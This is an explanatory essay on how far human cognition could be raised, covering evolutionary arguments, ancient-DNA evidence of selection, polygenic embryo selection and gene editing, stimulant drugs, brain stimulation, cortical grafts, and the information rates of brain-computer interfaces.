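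A commenter on *[LINK] “The Limits of Intelligence”*, an online discussion of Fox's article, asked why the same reasons wouldn't apply to a chimpanzee. Those reasons would apply, since our chimpanzee-like ancestors also faced longer signal paths, higher energy use and noisy axons. Yet the human brain still became about three times as large. These drawbacks reduce the net benefit of each improvement, but where growth stops also depends on how much an animal gains from being more intelligent. The drawbacks also needn't cancel the whole benefit. A brain of twice the volume would be only 26 percent wider, so at the same axon speed a signal would take 26 percent longer to cross it.

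### The evolutionary optimality challenge

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) agree in *The Wisdom of Nature* that people should be wary of trying to improve a system as complex as the brain. For any proposed enhancement, they ask why people haven't already evolved to be that way, a question they call the evolutionary optimality challenge. An enhancement is more plausible if conditions have changed since our ancestors' time, if people want something other than the greatest number of descendants, or if evolution couldn't have produced the change.

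Food and caesarean delivery are the usual examples of changed conditions, but the demands on the brain have changed too. Hunter-gatherers seem to have needed to count only to about five or ten, and nobody could read until about 5,000 years ago. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), an updated version of the argument, suggests that fairly small changes to the brain might make people much better at mathematics and reading. These changes might be worthwhile even if they left less of the cortex for smell or navigation.

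The traits people value don't always increase reproductive success, and intelligence may be an example. Bostrom and Sandberg note that people with higher IQs have fewer children in many modern societies. If that is still true (the studies they cite are from the 1970s and 1980s), selection could now be working against intelligence.

If a trait reduced reproductive success, it must have had some drawback, and people might dislike that drawback too. For example, scientists engineered "Doogie" mice to have better memories, but the mice were also more sensitive to pain. Bostrom and colleagues recommend caution whenever nobody can say what the drawback is likely to be.

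Evolution also can't produce every useful design. No animal could evolve a silicon chip to help it think. A better arrangement of neurons might need several mutations together, each harmful alone, so it might never arise. Even a useful mutation spreads slowly. Bostrom and colleagues say that a mutation that raises reproductive success by 0.1 percent takes 9,200 generations to go from 0.01 percent of the population to 50 percent. At 29 years per generation, that is about 270,000 years. Their figure fits a mutation that helps in a single copy, although they describe it as recessive, meaning that it helps only people who inherit two copies. A recessive mutation would take about ten million generations, because at first hardly anyone would have two copies.

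The challenge is easy to meet with a plausible story, because people can think of an ancestral disadvantage for almost any trait and often can't check whether it was real. A good answer removes one reason for doubting that an enhancement is possible, but doesn't show that anyone knows how to make it. Bostrom and colleagues accept this and present the challenge as an addition to clinical trials and detailed biology.

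### Trade-offs between mental abilities

More of a mental ability isn't always better, even for a single task. Suppose someone has to name as many animals as possible. Pets come quickly at first and then more slowly, so at some point it is better to switch to farm animals. Let F(t) be the share of a category that the person has named after t seconds, and T the time it takes to think of a new category. The person names animals fastest overall by switching when:

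F′(t) = F(t) / (t + T)

The left side is the current rate of finding new animals, and the right side is the average rate, including the time spent switching. If F(t) = 1 − e^(−0.6t) and T is 5 seconds, the best time to switch is after 2.9 seconds. Someone who switches after 1 second finds 28 percent fewer animals per second than someone who switches at the best time, and someone who switches after 10 seconds finds 36 percent fewer. A drug that prolongs attention could therefore help someone who switches too early but harm someone whose timing was already right.

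Some experiments fit this pattern. In 2005 researchers found that the stimulant modafinil improved performance only in people with lower IQs. In a 2009 study of amphetamines, people who had done badly on a word-association test did better, while those who had done well did worse. Chance could explain part of this, because people who score unusually low on one day tend to score higher on another, even without a drug.

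Different abilities may also compete with each other. The psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man named Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limit. But Shereshevskii had trouble remembering faces because he noticed every change of expression, so they never looked the same to him. Some savants have one spectacular skill and do poorly at most other things. People with high working-memory capacity are less likely to notice their own name in a conversation they are trying to ignore.

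This evidence is thin. Shereshevskii was one man, and a savant's skill and difficulties could both result from the same developmental condition. People who fail to hear their own name may simply be good at ignoring distractions. The evidence for *g* also suggests that mental abilities do not generally compete, because people who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others.

Trade-offs between mental abilities could still exist within each person. Money spent on a house can't be spent on a car, yet people with big houses tend to have expensive cars, because some people have more money. Similarly, some people's brains might work better in general, which would hide any trade-offs when comparing people.

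### Was selection still acting?

One reason some brains might work better in general is mutation load, the harmful DNA variants that selection hasn't yet removed. Every child is born with dozens of new mutations. Most do nothing, but a few do slight harm. A variant that lowers reproductive success by 0.1 percent takes about 700 generations, or 20,000 years, to become half as common, so everyone carries many such variants. Mutations that disable important brain genes can cause severe intellectual disability. Milder ones may also lower intelligence in healthy people, though how much is less certain. If they do, everyone would be more intelligent without them, even with the same basic brain design.

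Ancient DNA provides more direct evidence of selection. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) studied DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East during the past 18,000 years. They looked for genetic variants whose frequency kept rising or falling by more than migration and chance could explain. They also calculated polygenic scores, which predict a trait by adding up the small effects that many variants have in people today.

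Over ten thousand years, the average genetic score for performance on intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations. The score for years of schooling rose by 0.63 and the score for household income by 1.12. Most of the selection behind these increases happened more than about 2,000 years ago.

The score accounts for only a small part of the differences in IQ between people, so a rise of 0.74 standard deviations in the score predicts a rise of less than 11 IQ points. If the score accounted for 10 percent of the variance, the predicted rise would be 0.74 × √0.10 × 15, or about 3.5 points. The true genetic change could be larger, since the score misses many variants, or smaller, since variants may have had different effects in ancient people.

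Migration can look like selection, so Akbari and colleagues repeated the analysis for schooling, where they had the most data. They found the same trend when they used genetic effects measured in East Asians, whose population history is separate. They also found it, more weakly, with effects from studies that compare members of the same family, so migration alone probably doesn't explain the trend.

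It is harder to know what selection favoured. For most of this period nobody went to school or took tests. Many of the variants that raise these scores also lower the risk of type 2 diabetes, so selection might have favoured a healthier metabolism and raised the scores as a side effect. Akbari and colleagues found no trend in variants linked to brain volume, so if people did become more intelligent, larger brains probably weren't the reason.

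Other studies suggest that selection doesn't always act in the same direction. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Complex Traits in European Populations of Modern Humans* found that scores linked to cognition stayed level or fell slightly between the Early Upper Palaeolithic, over 30,000 years ago, and the arrival of farming. In Iceland, selection has lowered the score for schooling during the past century. Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026) didn't test cognitive traits in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, but they found that selection on many individual variants grew stronger or weaker over time. They identified only 24 clear signals of selection in Europe, compared with 479 in Akbari and colleagues' study, and they say it is still unclear how accurately weaker signals can be detected.

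### The best brain for reproduction

A trait is at a local optimum for fitness when any small change to it would leave people with fewer descendants. Selection then stops changing the trait, even if people could still become more intelligent. Suppose a slightly more intelligent brain would save one child in a thousand through better decisions but kill two in a thousand through hunger or difficult births. Selection would then keep the present brain. In a brain at the maximum for cognition, by contrast, no rearrangement of neurons could improve thinking, even one that reduced fitness.

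The evidence supports at most the claim that the human brain is at a local optimum. Cochrane et al. and Fox give good reasons to think that brain size, axon width and the number of connections are reasonably balanced, so changing only one would probably bring little benefit. But the ancient DNA results suggest that selection was still changing the frequency of variants linked to cognition a few thousand years ago, and the best balance has probably shifted again since then.

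The differences between living people are even stronger evidence that the average brain is well below the maximum. The best mathematicians have the same kinds of neurons as everyone else and heads of ordinary size. Much of their unusual ability must come from the genetic variants they inherited and how their brains developed. The models that put the human brain near its limit don't include either factor.

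## How far could genes, drugs and brain growth raise human cognition?

Because exceptional ability depends so much on inherited variants, the most direct way to make a more intelligent person is to change which variants a child starts with. Drugs, electric currents and grafts of brain tissue act later in life, so adults could use them at once or within a few years, whereas a genetically altered baby would take more than 20 years to become a researcher.

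### Choosing among embryos

Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos and must decide which one to transfer to the womb. A laboratory can read the DNA of a few cells from each embryo and calculate its polygenic score for intelligence. The parents can then choose the embryo with the highest score, without changing its DNA.

The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* points out that the benefit depends on how much siblings differ genetically and how well the score predicts those differences. The number of embryos matters too, so the expected gain over an average embryo is:

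gain = E(n) × r × s

E(n) is the expected highest value, in SDs, among n random draws from a bell curve, and it is 1.54 for ten draws. The accuracy r is the average IQ difference between siblings, in SDs, for each SD of difference in their scores. The spread of scores among siblings on the IQ scale is s. Siblings get their DNA from the same two parents, so their genetic variance is about half that of the population, and s is 15 × √½, or 10.6 points.

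The accuracy has to be measured between siblings because scores predict differences between strangers partly by picking up differences in their environments. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* explains that genetically similar people also tend to live in the same regions and share social circumstances, so a score can include environmental effects as if they were genetic. Comparing siblings removes most of this error, as it did for brain size.

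Herasight, a company that screens embryos, has tested its score this way. *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* compared 4,642 pairs of siblings from UK Biobank. Each SD of difference in score went with 0.355 SDs of difference on a 13-question reasoning test. Such a short test contains a lot of random error, and correcting for this raises the figure to 0.46. Combining it with a smaller American study of children gives 0.45. For ten embryos, the expected gain is therefore:

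1.54 × 0.45 × 10.6 = 7.3 IQ points

Without the correction, the gain would be 5.8 points. The correction is standard, but it treats everything stable in a short verbal and numerical test as general intelligence. The study's authors all work for Herasight, and the company keeps the details of its score secret, so outsiders can't rebuild it. No published study has tested children whose parents chose them as embryos for intelligence.

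The possible gain from using genetic scores has grown as studies have included more people. *Embryo editing* calculates that a 2013 score could add at most 2.6 points. *Embryo selection* puts the gain from the best score of 2016 at about 3 points. It also calculates that any score based on common variants could add at most 9 points, given how much of the variation in test scores those variants explained.

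| Score | Gain from the best of 10 embryos |
|---|---|
| 2013 | at most 2.6 points |
| 2016 | about 3 points |
| Herasight's current score | about 7 points |
| Perfect score based on common variants | about 9 points |

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, were more optimistic about what scores would eventually achieve. They assumed that the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos would have an SD of 7.5 points, so selecting the best of ten would gain 11.5 points. With Herasight's score, the SD is only about 4.8. Even with their higher figure, Shulman and Bostrom expected the effect on society over the following 50 years to be significant but probably not drastic, and the newer numbers are consistent with that.

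Each additional embryo adds less to the expected gain from selection. The best of 100 would be about 12 IQ points above average, and the best of 1,000 about 15.5. A typical IVF cycle produces only about five viable embryos, which gives a gain of 5.5 points. Failed transfers also reduce the gain. If each transfer has a 50 percent chance of leading to a birth, and the parents try ten embryos in order of score, the expected gain falls from 7.3 points to 5.3.

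Parents usually care about health as well. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* describes how two companies combine disease risks into a single index of health or longevity. If parents give equal weight to intelligence and an unrelated health index, the gain in each falls by a factor of √2, which leaves about 5 IQ points. The gain also depends on ancestry, because most of the people in the underlying studies were of European descent. In the American sample, the effect of Herasight's score was about 66 percent as large in African Americans as in European Americans. It was 59 percent as large in East Asian Americans, but the sample included only 136 of them.

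Even a small average gain makes very high scores noticeably more common. If a group's average rises from 100 to 107.3 and its spread stays the same, the share of people above 145 rises from about one in 740 to one in 170.

### A product on sale

Parents can already buy embryo screening that includes predictions about intelligence. Stein (2026), in *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*, reports that Herasight screens embryos for height, longevity and IQ as well as disease. A competitor, Nucleus Genomics, also offers intelligence predictions, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*.

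In September 2026 Nucleus advertised a difference of 14 IQ points among ten embryos. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) explains that this is the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring embryos. The gain over an average embryo is half that, about 7 points. Nucleus says its score accounts for 19 percent of the variance in ability between siblings. The square root of 0.19 gives an accuracy of 0.44, which implies a gain of 7.1 points, so the two companies' claims agree closely.

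A week before Nucleus announced this, the US advertising industry's watchdog recommended that the company stop implying that it can accurately tell which embryo will be the smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal. The watchdog's criticism is reasonable even if the 7 points are real, because at Herasight's accuracy the sibling with the higher score would have the higher IQ only about 64 percent of the time. Freedom Bunker also reports that in December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, the main US professional body for fertility doctors, said that polygenic screening "should not be used clinically at this time".

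A child conceived in late 2026 would turn 25 in 2052.

### How much room the genome leaves

Embryo selection can only choose among the combinations of genetic variants that two parents produce. In *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*, Hsu (2014) argues that far better combinations are possible. Hsu is a physicist who co-founded a company that sells embryo screening.

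A simplified version of his model shows why. Suppose that 10,000 variants each lower intelligence by the same tiny amount, and that one person in ten carries each of them. The average person then carries 1,000. The number carried has an SD of √(10,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 30, so someone three SDs above average in intelligence carries about 910. Of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived, the one with the fewest would still carry about 800. Someone who carried none would be 1,000 ÷ 30, or about 33, SDs above average.

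Hsu's own estimate is about 100 SDs, because his simplest calculation ignores how common the variants are. Neither number is meaningful as an IQ score, but both are far above the 6 SDs he suggests for John von Neumann, which is what matters for his argument.

The estimate of 10,000 variants is weak. Hsu compared the DNA of several thousand people and found that those one SD apart in ability differed at about 40 extra places, but the noise in this measurement was larger, at 50 to 100 places. His argument doesn't depend on the estimate, though, because with only 1,000 variants the same model still leaves room for about 10.5 SDs.

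Breeders have produced changes this large in other species. After more than 100 generations of selection, maize bred for high oil content differs from maize bred for low oil content by 32 of the original population's standard deviations. Wild chickens lay about one egg a month, while farm chickens lay almost one a day. These results show that ordinary genetic variants can add up to traits not found in any wild population. They give less reason to expect similar success with human brains, because breeders could check every generation and discard the failures, and they accepted health problems in animals that no parent would want for a child.

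The calculation also assumes that the effects of variants add up, which is roughly true among living people. Hsu cites IQ correlations that roughly follow the share of genes people have in common: 0.77 for identical twins raised apart, 0.47 for siblings raised together and 0.05 for unrelated children adopted into the same family. *The Genetic and Environmental Architecture of the Human Functional Connectome* (2026) attributes 66 percent of the variation in fluid intelligence (reasoning about unfamiliar problems) to additive genetic effects, although some other mental abilities showed signs of interactions between variants.

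### Editing and repeated selection

GeneSmith and kman (2025), in *How to Make Superbabies*, propose to use this room by editing DNA directly. They co-founded a gene-editing company and were about to raise money for it when they published the post. They estimate that 500 well-chosen edits would raise an embryo's expected IQ by about 50 points, compared with 12 points for choosing the best of 500 embryos. Each edit adds about a tenth of a point, and the next one adds almost as much. Selection depends on an embryo inheriting the right variants by chance, so gaining 50 points in a single round with Herasight's score would take roughly 10^25 embryos.

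The obvious method is to inject an editing tool such as CRISPR, which changes DNA at a chosen place, into a newly fertilised egg. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui did this in 2018, and three children were born. But the edits have to happen within about a day, before the egg divides, or only some cells will have them. GeneSmith and kman think this allows perhaps five edits, far too few to affect intelligence much.

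Their plan is to edit stem cells, which can multiply in a dish:

1. Make a few edits in a batch of stem cells.
2. Grow copies and read their DNA to find cells with the right changes and no serious errors.
3. Repeat with those cells until all the edits are in place.
4. Turn the finished cells into an embryo.

The last step used to be impossible, because human stem cells lose the ability to form a whole body once they grow in a dish. In 2023 Sergiy Velychko and his collaborators created super-SOX, an altered version of one of the proteins that turn skin cells into stem cells. They used it to grow whole mice from stem cells, and embryos from their best cell line led to live births 90 percent of the time. Early results with human cells looked promising, but nobody had tested the method in monkeys when the post appeared. A human embryo made this way would also need cells from a donor embryo to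 form the placenta.

The first step is also far from ready. The plan requires about 500 edits in the same cells, and the record in early 2025 was about ten. In the United States, a clause in the annual budget law bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to edit embryos that will become people. More than a dozen countries have no such ban.

Embryo selection could also be repeated over many generations without gene editing and without anyone being born in between. A laboratory would take stem cells from the highest-scoring embryo in each of several batches, turn them into eggs and sperm, create new embryos and select again. Shulman and Bostrom calculated that ten rounds of choosing one embryo in ten might add as many as 130 points. At Herasight's accuracy, each round would add 7.3 points, for a total of 73. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the embryos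 would become more closely related and vary less, and the score would predict less well as each generation reshuffled the DNA. Several start-ups are trying to make human eggs from stem cells.

Either method would take years to develop, and the children would then have to grow up. GeneSmith and kman think there is a more than 50 percent chance that AI takes over the world before then. A gene editor that worked in adult brains would avoid the wait for children to grow up. In one mouse experiment, an editor carried into the brain by a virus made the intended change in about 60 percent of neurons. But many of the variants probably act while the brain is forming, so changing them in an adult would have less effect.

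### Why 500 edits might add less than 50 points

Polygenic scores rely on marker variants, many of which have no effect on intelligence themselves. Children inherit DNA in long stretches, so a marker can predict intelligence because it lies near a variant that affects it. This hardly matters for embryo selection, since the chosen embryo inherits the whole stretch, but it is a serious problem for editing, because changing a marker that has no effect would not change intelligence.

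The 50-point estimate allows for some of this uncertainty, but critics in the discussion of *How to Make Superbabies* doubted that it allowed for enough. One found mistakes that inflated the gain by about half. The estimate later rose to about 85 points after corrections and a switch to a more accurate score, so it depends heavily on the assumptions. *Superbabies putting the pieces together* notes that reasonable experts disagree about how good these scores are. If two thirds of the edits did nothing, and the model hadn't already allowed for this, the 50-point gain would shrink to 17 points.

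The effects might also stop adding up when many variants are combined. Hsu explains that interactions between rare variants are hard to see in living people because few people carry any given combination. If one person in ten carries each of two variants, only one in a hundred carries both. Effects can therefore look additive even if the underlying biology isn't. A heavily edited genome would contain combinations that no living person has, and nobody has measured their effects.

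A commenter in the same discussion describes a likely way for this to go wrong. Suppose that many variants all push the same feature of the brain in one direction, such as how readily synapses change. A little more of it may be good for almost everyone, while far too much would be harmful. For example, let the gain in IQ points from moving the feature by x SDs be:

gain = 5x − 0.25x²

At two SDs, the gain is 9 points, while a straight line would predict 10. The curvature accounts for only 0.5 percent of the variance this feature produces among ordinary people, so researchers could easily miss it. But the gain peaks at 25 points at 10 SDs and falls to zero at 20 SDs, where the straight line predicts 100.

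This is the strongest objection to gains of many SDs, because data from ordinary people cannot rule it out. It has less force against smaller gains. Spreading the edits across many features would keep each feature close to its normal range, and editors could stay within the range the data cover. GeneSmith and kman advise against going much beyond natural human variation in the first generation.

Variants that affect intelligence may also affect other traits. In Freethought Blogs' *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube* (2016), the biologist PZ Myers ridicules the idea of turning every relevant gene up to its maximum. He compares Hsu to a car designer who changes every part to make the car faster and forgets what else the parts are for. Slate Star Codex's *Myers' Race Car Versus The General Fitness Factor* (2016) replies that good traits tend to go together. Many variants that lower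 intelligence may simply be slightly harmful mutations, and removing them should improve health too.

The available data favour the reply, at least within the normal range. Among more than 5,000 American children, those with higher scores from Herasight's predictor had fewer symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), fewer psychotic-like symptoms and no more autistic traits. These comparisons were between children from different families, so better homes may explain some of the benefit. Nor can they be used to detect a side effect that appears only after hundreds of edits.

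Editing itself causes damage when the tool changes the wrong part of the DNA. If each edit has a 0.1 percent chance of a harmful error, 61 percent of cells will have none after 500 edits. At 1 percent, fewer than one cell in a hundred will have none. Checking the DNA after each round lets a laboratory discard the bad cells, provided it can recognise which errors are harmful. The laboratory also has to check the chemical marks that control genes. Cells in the super-SOX experiments lost some of these marks, and DNA sequencing alone doesn't detect the loss.

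### Drugs and electrical stimulation

Stimulants take effect within an hour or two. Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, and amphetamines increase the signalling of dopamine and noradrenaline, chemicals that help the frontal cortex hold attention on a task. Modafinil, which doctors prescribe for excessive sleepiness, also raises dopamine.

In 2020 Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled placebo-controlled trials in healthy adults who weren't sleep-deprived. Methylphenidate improved performance by 0.21 standard deviations and modafinil by 0.12, while amphetamine had no significant effect. On an IQ scale these gains would be about 3 and 2 points, but they came from specific tests, chiefly of memory and attention, and they last only as long as the drug does. Tired people may gain more, because a stimulant partly restores the performance lost to lack of sleep.

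Results on harder tasks are less encouraging. In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 people each of the three drugs and a placebo on different days. Participants had to choose which objects to pack in a bag of limited capacity to get the highest total value, a task that is more like research than a test of attention is. On the drugs, they spent more time and tried more combinations, but the value they packed was slightly lower. Those who did best on the placebo tended to do worse than average on the drugs.

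Electrical stimulation has a similar record. The simplest form passes a weak constant current through the scalp, which makes neurons below the electrode slightly more or less likely to fire. In 2015 Jared Horvath and colleagues pooled single-session experiments on healthy people and found no reliable effect on any mental ability they examined. Alternating currents, which are meant to strengthen or synchronise brain rhythms, look more promising. A 2023 meta-analysis by Shrey Grover and colleagues found modest cognitive improvements across about a hundred studies, which included older people and psychiatric patients as well as healthy adults. Most of the studies measured effects during stimulation or soon after, so they don't show a lasting increase in intelligence.

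Drugs and electrical currents change how a brain uses its existing neurons and connections, but they do not add neurons or link distant regions that lack a connection. This probably explains why the gains are small, since a healthy brain already adjusts its own chemistry to the task.

### Growing more cortex

The cells that produce cortical neurons first multiply by dividing in two, then start making neurons. One extra round of division before that switch would roughly double the number of neurons. The human cortex makes nearly all its neurons before birth, so any treatment to add more would have to act during pregnancy or through the embryo's genes. Prolonging brain growth after birth would mainly add synapses, supporting cells and myelin.

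In 2020 Michael Heide and colleagues put ARHGAP11B, a gene that only humans have, into marmoset monkey embryos. About 100 days into the pregnancy, the fetuses had a larger cortex than normal, with folds that marmosets usually lack. The researchers ended the pregnancies at that point for ethical reasons, so nobody knows whether the animals would have been more intelligent, or even healthy.

Differences in brain size and IQ among living people suggest that a brain 50 percent larger would add roughly 17 to 23 IQ points. But enlargement can also cause serious harm, as it does in severe megalencephaly. A mistake would be permanent, and parents might not discover it for years. If the brain took longer to grow, the child might also take longer to mature.

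Grafts could in principle add neurons to an adult brain. In 2022 a group led by Sergiu Pașca at Stanford grew small balls of human cortical tissue from stem cells and put them into the brains of newborn rats, where they grew to fill about a third of one hemisphere. The grafts joined circuits for both sensation and behaviour. Some of the human neurons responded when the researchers moved the rat's whiskers, and trained rats licked for a reward when the researchers activated the graft with light.

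Grafting neurons into an adult human would be much harder. The rats were newborn, when long axons are still growing toward their targets, and they lacked a normal immune system, which could have rejected the graft. Human neurons also mature slowly, so a graft might take years to become useful, and it would have to fit inside a rigid skull.

Grafted human cells improved learning in mice in a 2013 experiment. A team including Steven Goldman and Maiken Nedergaard put human glial progenitors, which develop into the brain's supporting cells, into newborn mice. As adults, these mice learned faster than mice given grafts of mouse cells. People already have human glia, so the same treatment would not give them a comparable benefit. Most interest in grafts for people concerns repair. The biologist Jean Hébert, whose work GeneSmith and kman mention, wants to replace ageing brain tissue bit by bit.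 That could preserve a person's abilities for longer without raising them above their original level.

### Which limits each route could move

The table gives a rough judgement for each route, on the assumption that it works as its supporters hope.

| Route | Firing rate | Conduction | Energy | Size | Working memory | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | no | hardly | no | slightly | slightly | hardly |
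| Hundreds of edits, or repeated selection | perhaps a little | perhaps a little | perhaps a little | yes | probably | perhaps a little |
| Stimulant drugs | no | no | no | no | slightly, for hours | hardly |
| Electrical stimulation | changes timing only | no | no | no | slightly, unreliably | no |
| Longer growth before birth | no | no, distances increase | needs more | yes | unknown | unlikely |
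| Cortical grafts | no | no | needs more | only if the skull has room | unknown | unlikely |

Gene edits could perhaps raise neurons' firing rate and conduction speed, because genes determine how ion channels and myelin are built, and some animals' neurons fire faster than ours. But the genetic variants that differ between people are unlikely to change neural speed by more than a small fraction. Making neurons several times as fast would require redesigning them, and nobody knows how to do that.

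### Could more people be like the most intelligent people alive?

Supporters of enhancement often argue that large gains must be possible without faster neurons, because living people already differ so much in intelligence. The evidence on reaction times supports the point about neurons. If the Scottish results are extended in a straight line, a 30-year-old four SDs above average in intelligence should press a button only about 80 milliseconds sooner than an average person, so neurons that work many times faster can't be what makes such people exceptional.

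Extra ability also seems to have practical value, even at levels most people never reach. Hsu cites a 1952 book by the psychologist Anne Roe, who gave difficult tests to 64 eminent scientists and found median scores around four standard deviations above average. Scores that high are imprecise, and becoming a scientist takes more than talent. But a much larger study followed gifted children from the age of 13 and found that those in the top 1 in 10,000 later produced more patents and publications than those who barely reached the top 1 in 100.

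Copying the genes of the most intelligent people wouldn't fully copy their intelligence. The correlation of 0.77 between identical twins raised apart implies that the twin of someone with an IQ of 160 would average about 146. The remaining 14 points come from upbringing, chance events in development and errors in the test. Enhancement could still produce an average IQ of 160, but it would require a better genome than a typical person with that IQ has.

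Average IQ scores also rose during the 20th century without any genetic enhancement, by as much as 30 points on some tests in some countries. This pattern is called the Flynn effect, and its likely causes are better food and more schooling. American adults in 1900 had spent an average of only about seven years at school. The gains were uneven across mental skills, so they don't show that people became two standard deviations more intelligent in every sense. Most children in rich countries have already had much of the benefit of better food and schooling.

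The argument from living people is therefore sound for gains of up to about four SDs, or 60 IQ points for an average person. The case for larger gains rests on Hsu's calculations and the experience of animal breeders. The argument also mainly concerns the quality of thinking rather than its speed. The most intelligent people alive read, speak and type at ordinary human rates. Someone enhanced to their level would probably find better answers to a research problem, but would still need months for a project that takes those people months.

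## Could a brain-computer interface raise the limit?

A brain-computer interface (BCI) might let people communicate faster than they can by speaking or typing, because it exchanges signals with the brain directly. The most capable BCIs are implants, and so far almost everyone who has one is severely paralysed.

### How an implant turns spikes into words

Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe the implant of a 45-year-old man they call T15. He has ALS, a disease that destroys the neurons controlling the muscles, and he can no longer speak clearly. Surgeons put four grids of 64 electrodes into the part of his cortex that controls speech. The system works like this:

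1. T15 tries to say a sentence, and neurons near the electrodes fire in patterns that depend on the sounds he is attempting.
2. The electrodes pick up the voltage changes, and a computer summarises them, for example by counting the spikes in each short interval.
3. Every 80 milliseconds, an AI program called a decoder estimates how likely each English speech sound is.
4. A language model finds the most likely words that fit those sounds, from a vocabulary of over 125,000.
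5. The words appear on a screen, and a synthetic copy of his former voice can read them aloud.

The decoder learns from sentences that T15 copies from the screen, because researchers then know what he was trying to say. A cursor decoder learns in a similar way. T15 imagines moving his hand, and the decoder turns the firing rates into a direction and a speed. A single neuron might fire at 20 Hz for a movement to the left and 10 Hz for one to the right. Its firing rate is too noisy to rely on alone, but many neurons together give a fairly accurate estimate of the movement.

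The signals drift as electrodes shift and neurons change, so decoders become less accurate. Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) reports that participants in Neuralink's trials spent an average of 55 minutes a week recalibrating their decoders. The company has trained its software on more than 50,000 hours of recordings, and some participants now need only about 10 minutes a week.

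### Three meanings of bandwidth

Jiang distinguishes three quantities that "bandwidth" can refer to. Interface capacity is how much signal a device can record or deliver. Decodable neural information is how much a computer can work out from that signal. The third quantity, which matters most for enhancement, is how much the user means or understands.

Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes. If each takes 20,000 samples per second at 10 bits per sample, its capacity is:

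1,024 × 20,000 × 10 = 205 million bits/s

Neuralink's fastest user sends about 11 bits per second, or one bit for every 18 million the implant records. Much of the recording is noise or repeats what a neighbouring electrode picks up. The extra capacity is still useful. Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, compares an implant to a speed camera. Each character on a number plate takes only 8 bits to transmit, but a camera with eight pixels couldn't read the plate (*The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*).

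A computer can also decode things the user never meant to say. A word may be active in the brain as one of several candidates, or a person may prepare a movement and then cancel it. In 2025 Erin Kunz and colleagues found that implants in speech areas could pick up numbers people were counting silently, though nobody had asked them to communicate the numbers. The researchers also tested an imagined password that unlocks the decoder. Jiang argues that the more unspoken thought decoders can detect, the more the user has to select and confirm, which limits the speed of communication.

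### Calculating a bit rate

Many BCI researchers measure performance with a formula named after Jonathan Wolpaw:

bits per selection = log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P) / (N − 1)]

N is the number of options and P is the probability that the system selects the right one. The first term is the information in a perfect choice, and the other two subtract the information lost to errors. Dividing the result by the time per selection gives bits per second.

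Ming, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *High-Density EEG Enables the Fastest Visual Brain-Computer Interfaces*, tested a system that needs no surgery. Healthy people wore a cap of electrodes and looked at a screen of squares, each flickering at its own frequency. The visual cortex responds at the frequency of the square a person looks at, and the pattern across the scalp shows which part of the square it is. One participant had 160 targets, an accuracy of 96.5 percent and 0.75 seconds per selection:

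7.322 − 0.050 − 0.425 = 6.847 bits

6.847 ÷ 0.75 s = 9.1 bits/s

The average for ten people was 7.9 bits per second. Ming and colleagues calculate a theoretical rate of 61 bits per second, but that counts only 0.04 seconds of flicker per selection and leaves out the half second allowed for finding the next target. The computer also told participants which target to look at, so they didn't have to decide anything. In effect, the system detects where someone is looking, which a camera can do too.

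*The WIN-speller* points out that the formula assumes every option is equally likely, which makes it misleading for language. For someone who produced 56 words per minute from a 125,000-word vocabulary with 99 percent accuracy, the formula gives nearly 16 bits per second. At Shannon's estimate of about 1 bit per character, English text produced at that speed carries only 4.7 bits per second. *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Jayalath, Ballyk and Parker Jones, 2026) proposes measuring speech systems against the words a user is likely to want. By that measure, a very accurate system with a small vocabulary may score badly because it can't express much of what the user would say.

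### Handwriting, speech and cursors

In 2021 Francis Willett and colleagues recorded from the motor cortex of a man with a spinal cord injury while he imagined writing letters by hand. He produced 90 characters, or about 18 words, per minute. *The evolution of speech communication devices for anarthria* reports that the letters were 94.1 percent accurate and that autocorrect raised this to 99 percent, but it mistakenly gives the speed as 90 words per minute. In 2026 a man using an imagined keyboard reached 22 words per minute, with errors in 1.6 percent of words (Live in the Future's *110 Characters Per Minute, 1.6% Errors*).

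Decoding attempted speech is faster. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* describes a system from 2023 that reached 62 words per minute. It got 9.1 percent of words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary and 23.8 percent wrong with 125,000 words. Another group's system reached 78 words per minute that year and got 25 percent of words wrong. For comparison, *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* gives 36 words per minute for smartphone typing and 160 for conversation.

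Accuracy has improved a lot since then. T15 used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, including to keep a full-time job. He communicated almost two million words at an average of 56 per minute. Card and colleagues report over 99 percent accuracy when he copied sentences aloud at about 31 words per minute, and 96.5 percent when he mouthed them silently at 50. But in everyday use, he rated 53 percent of sentences as completely correct without editing.

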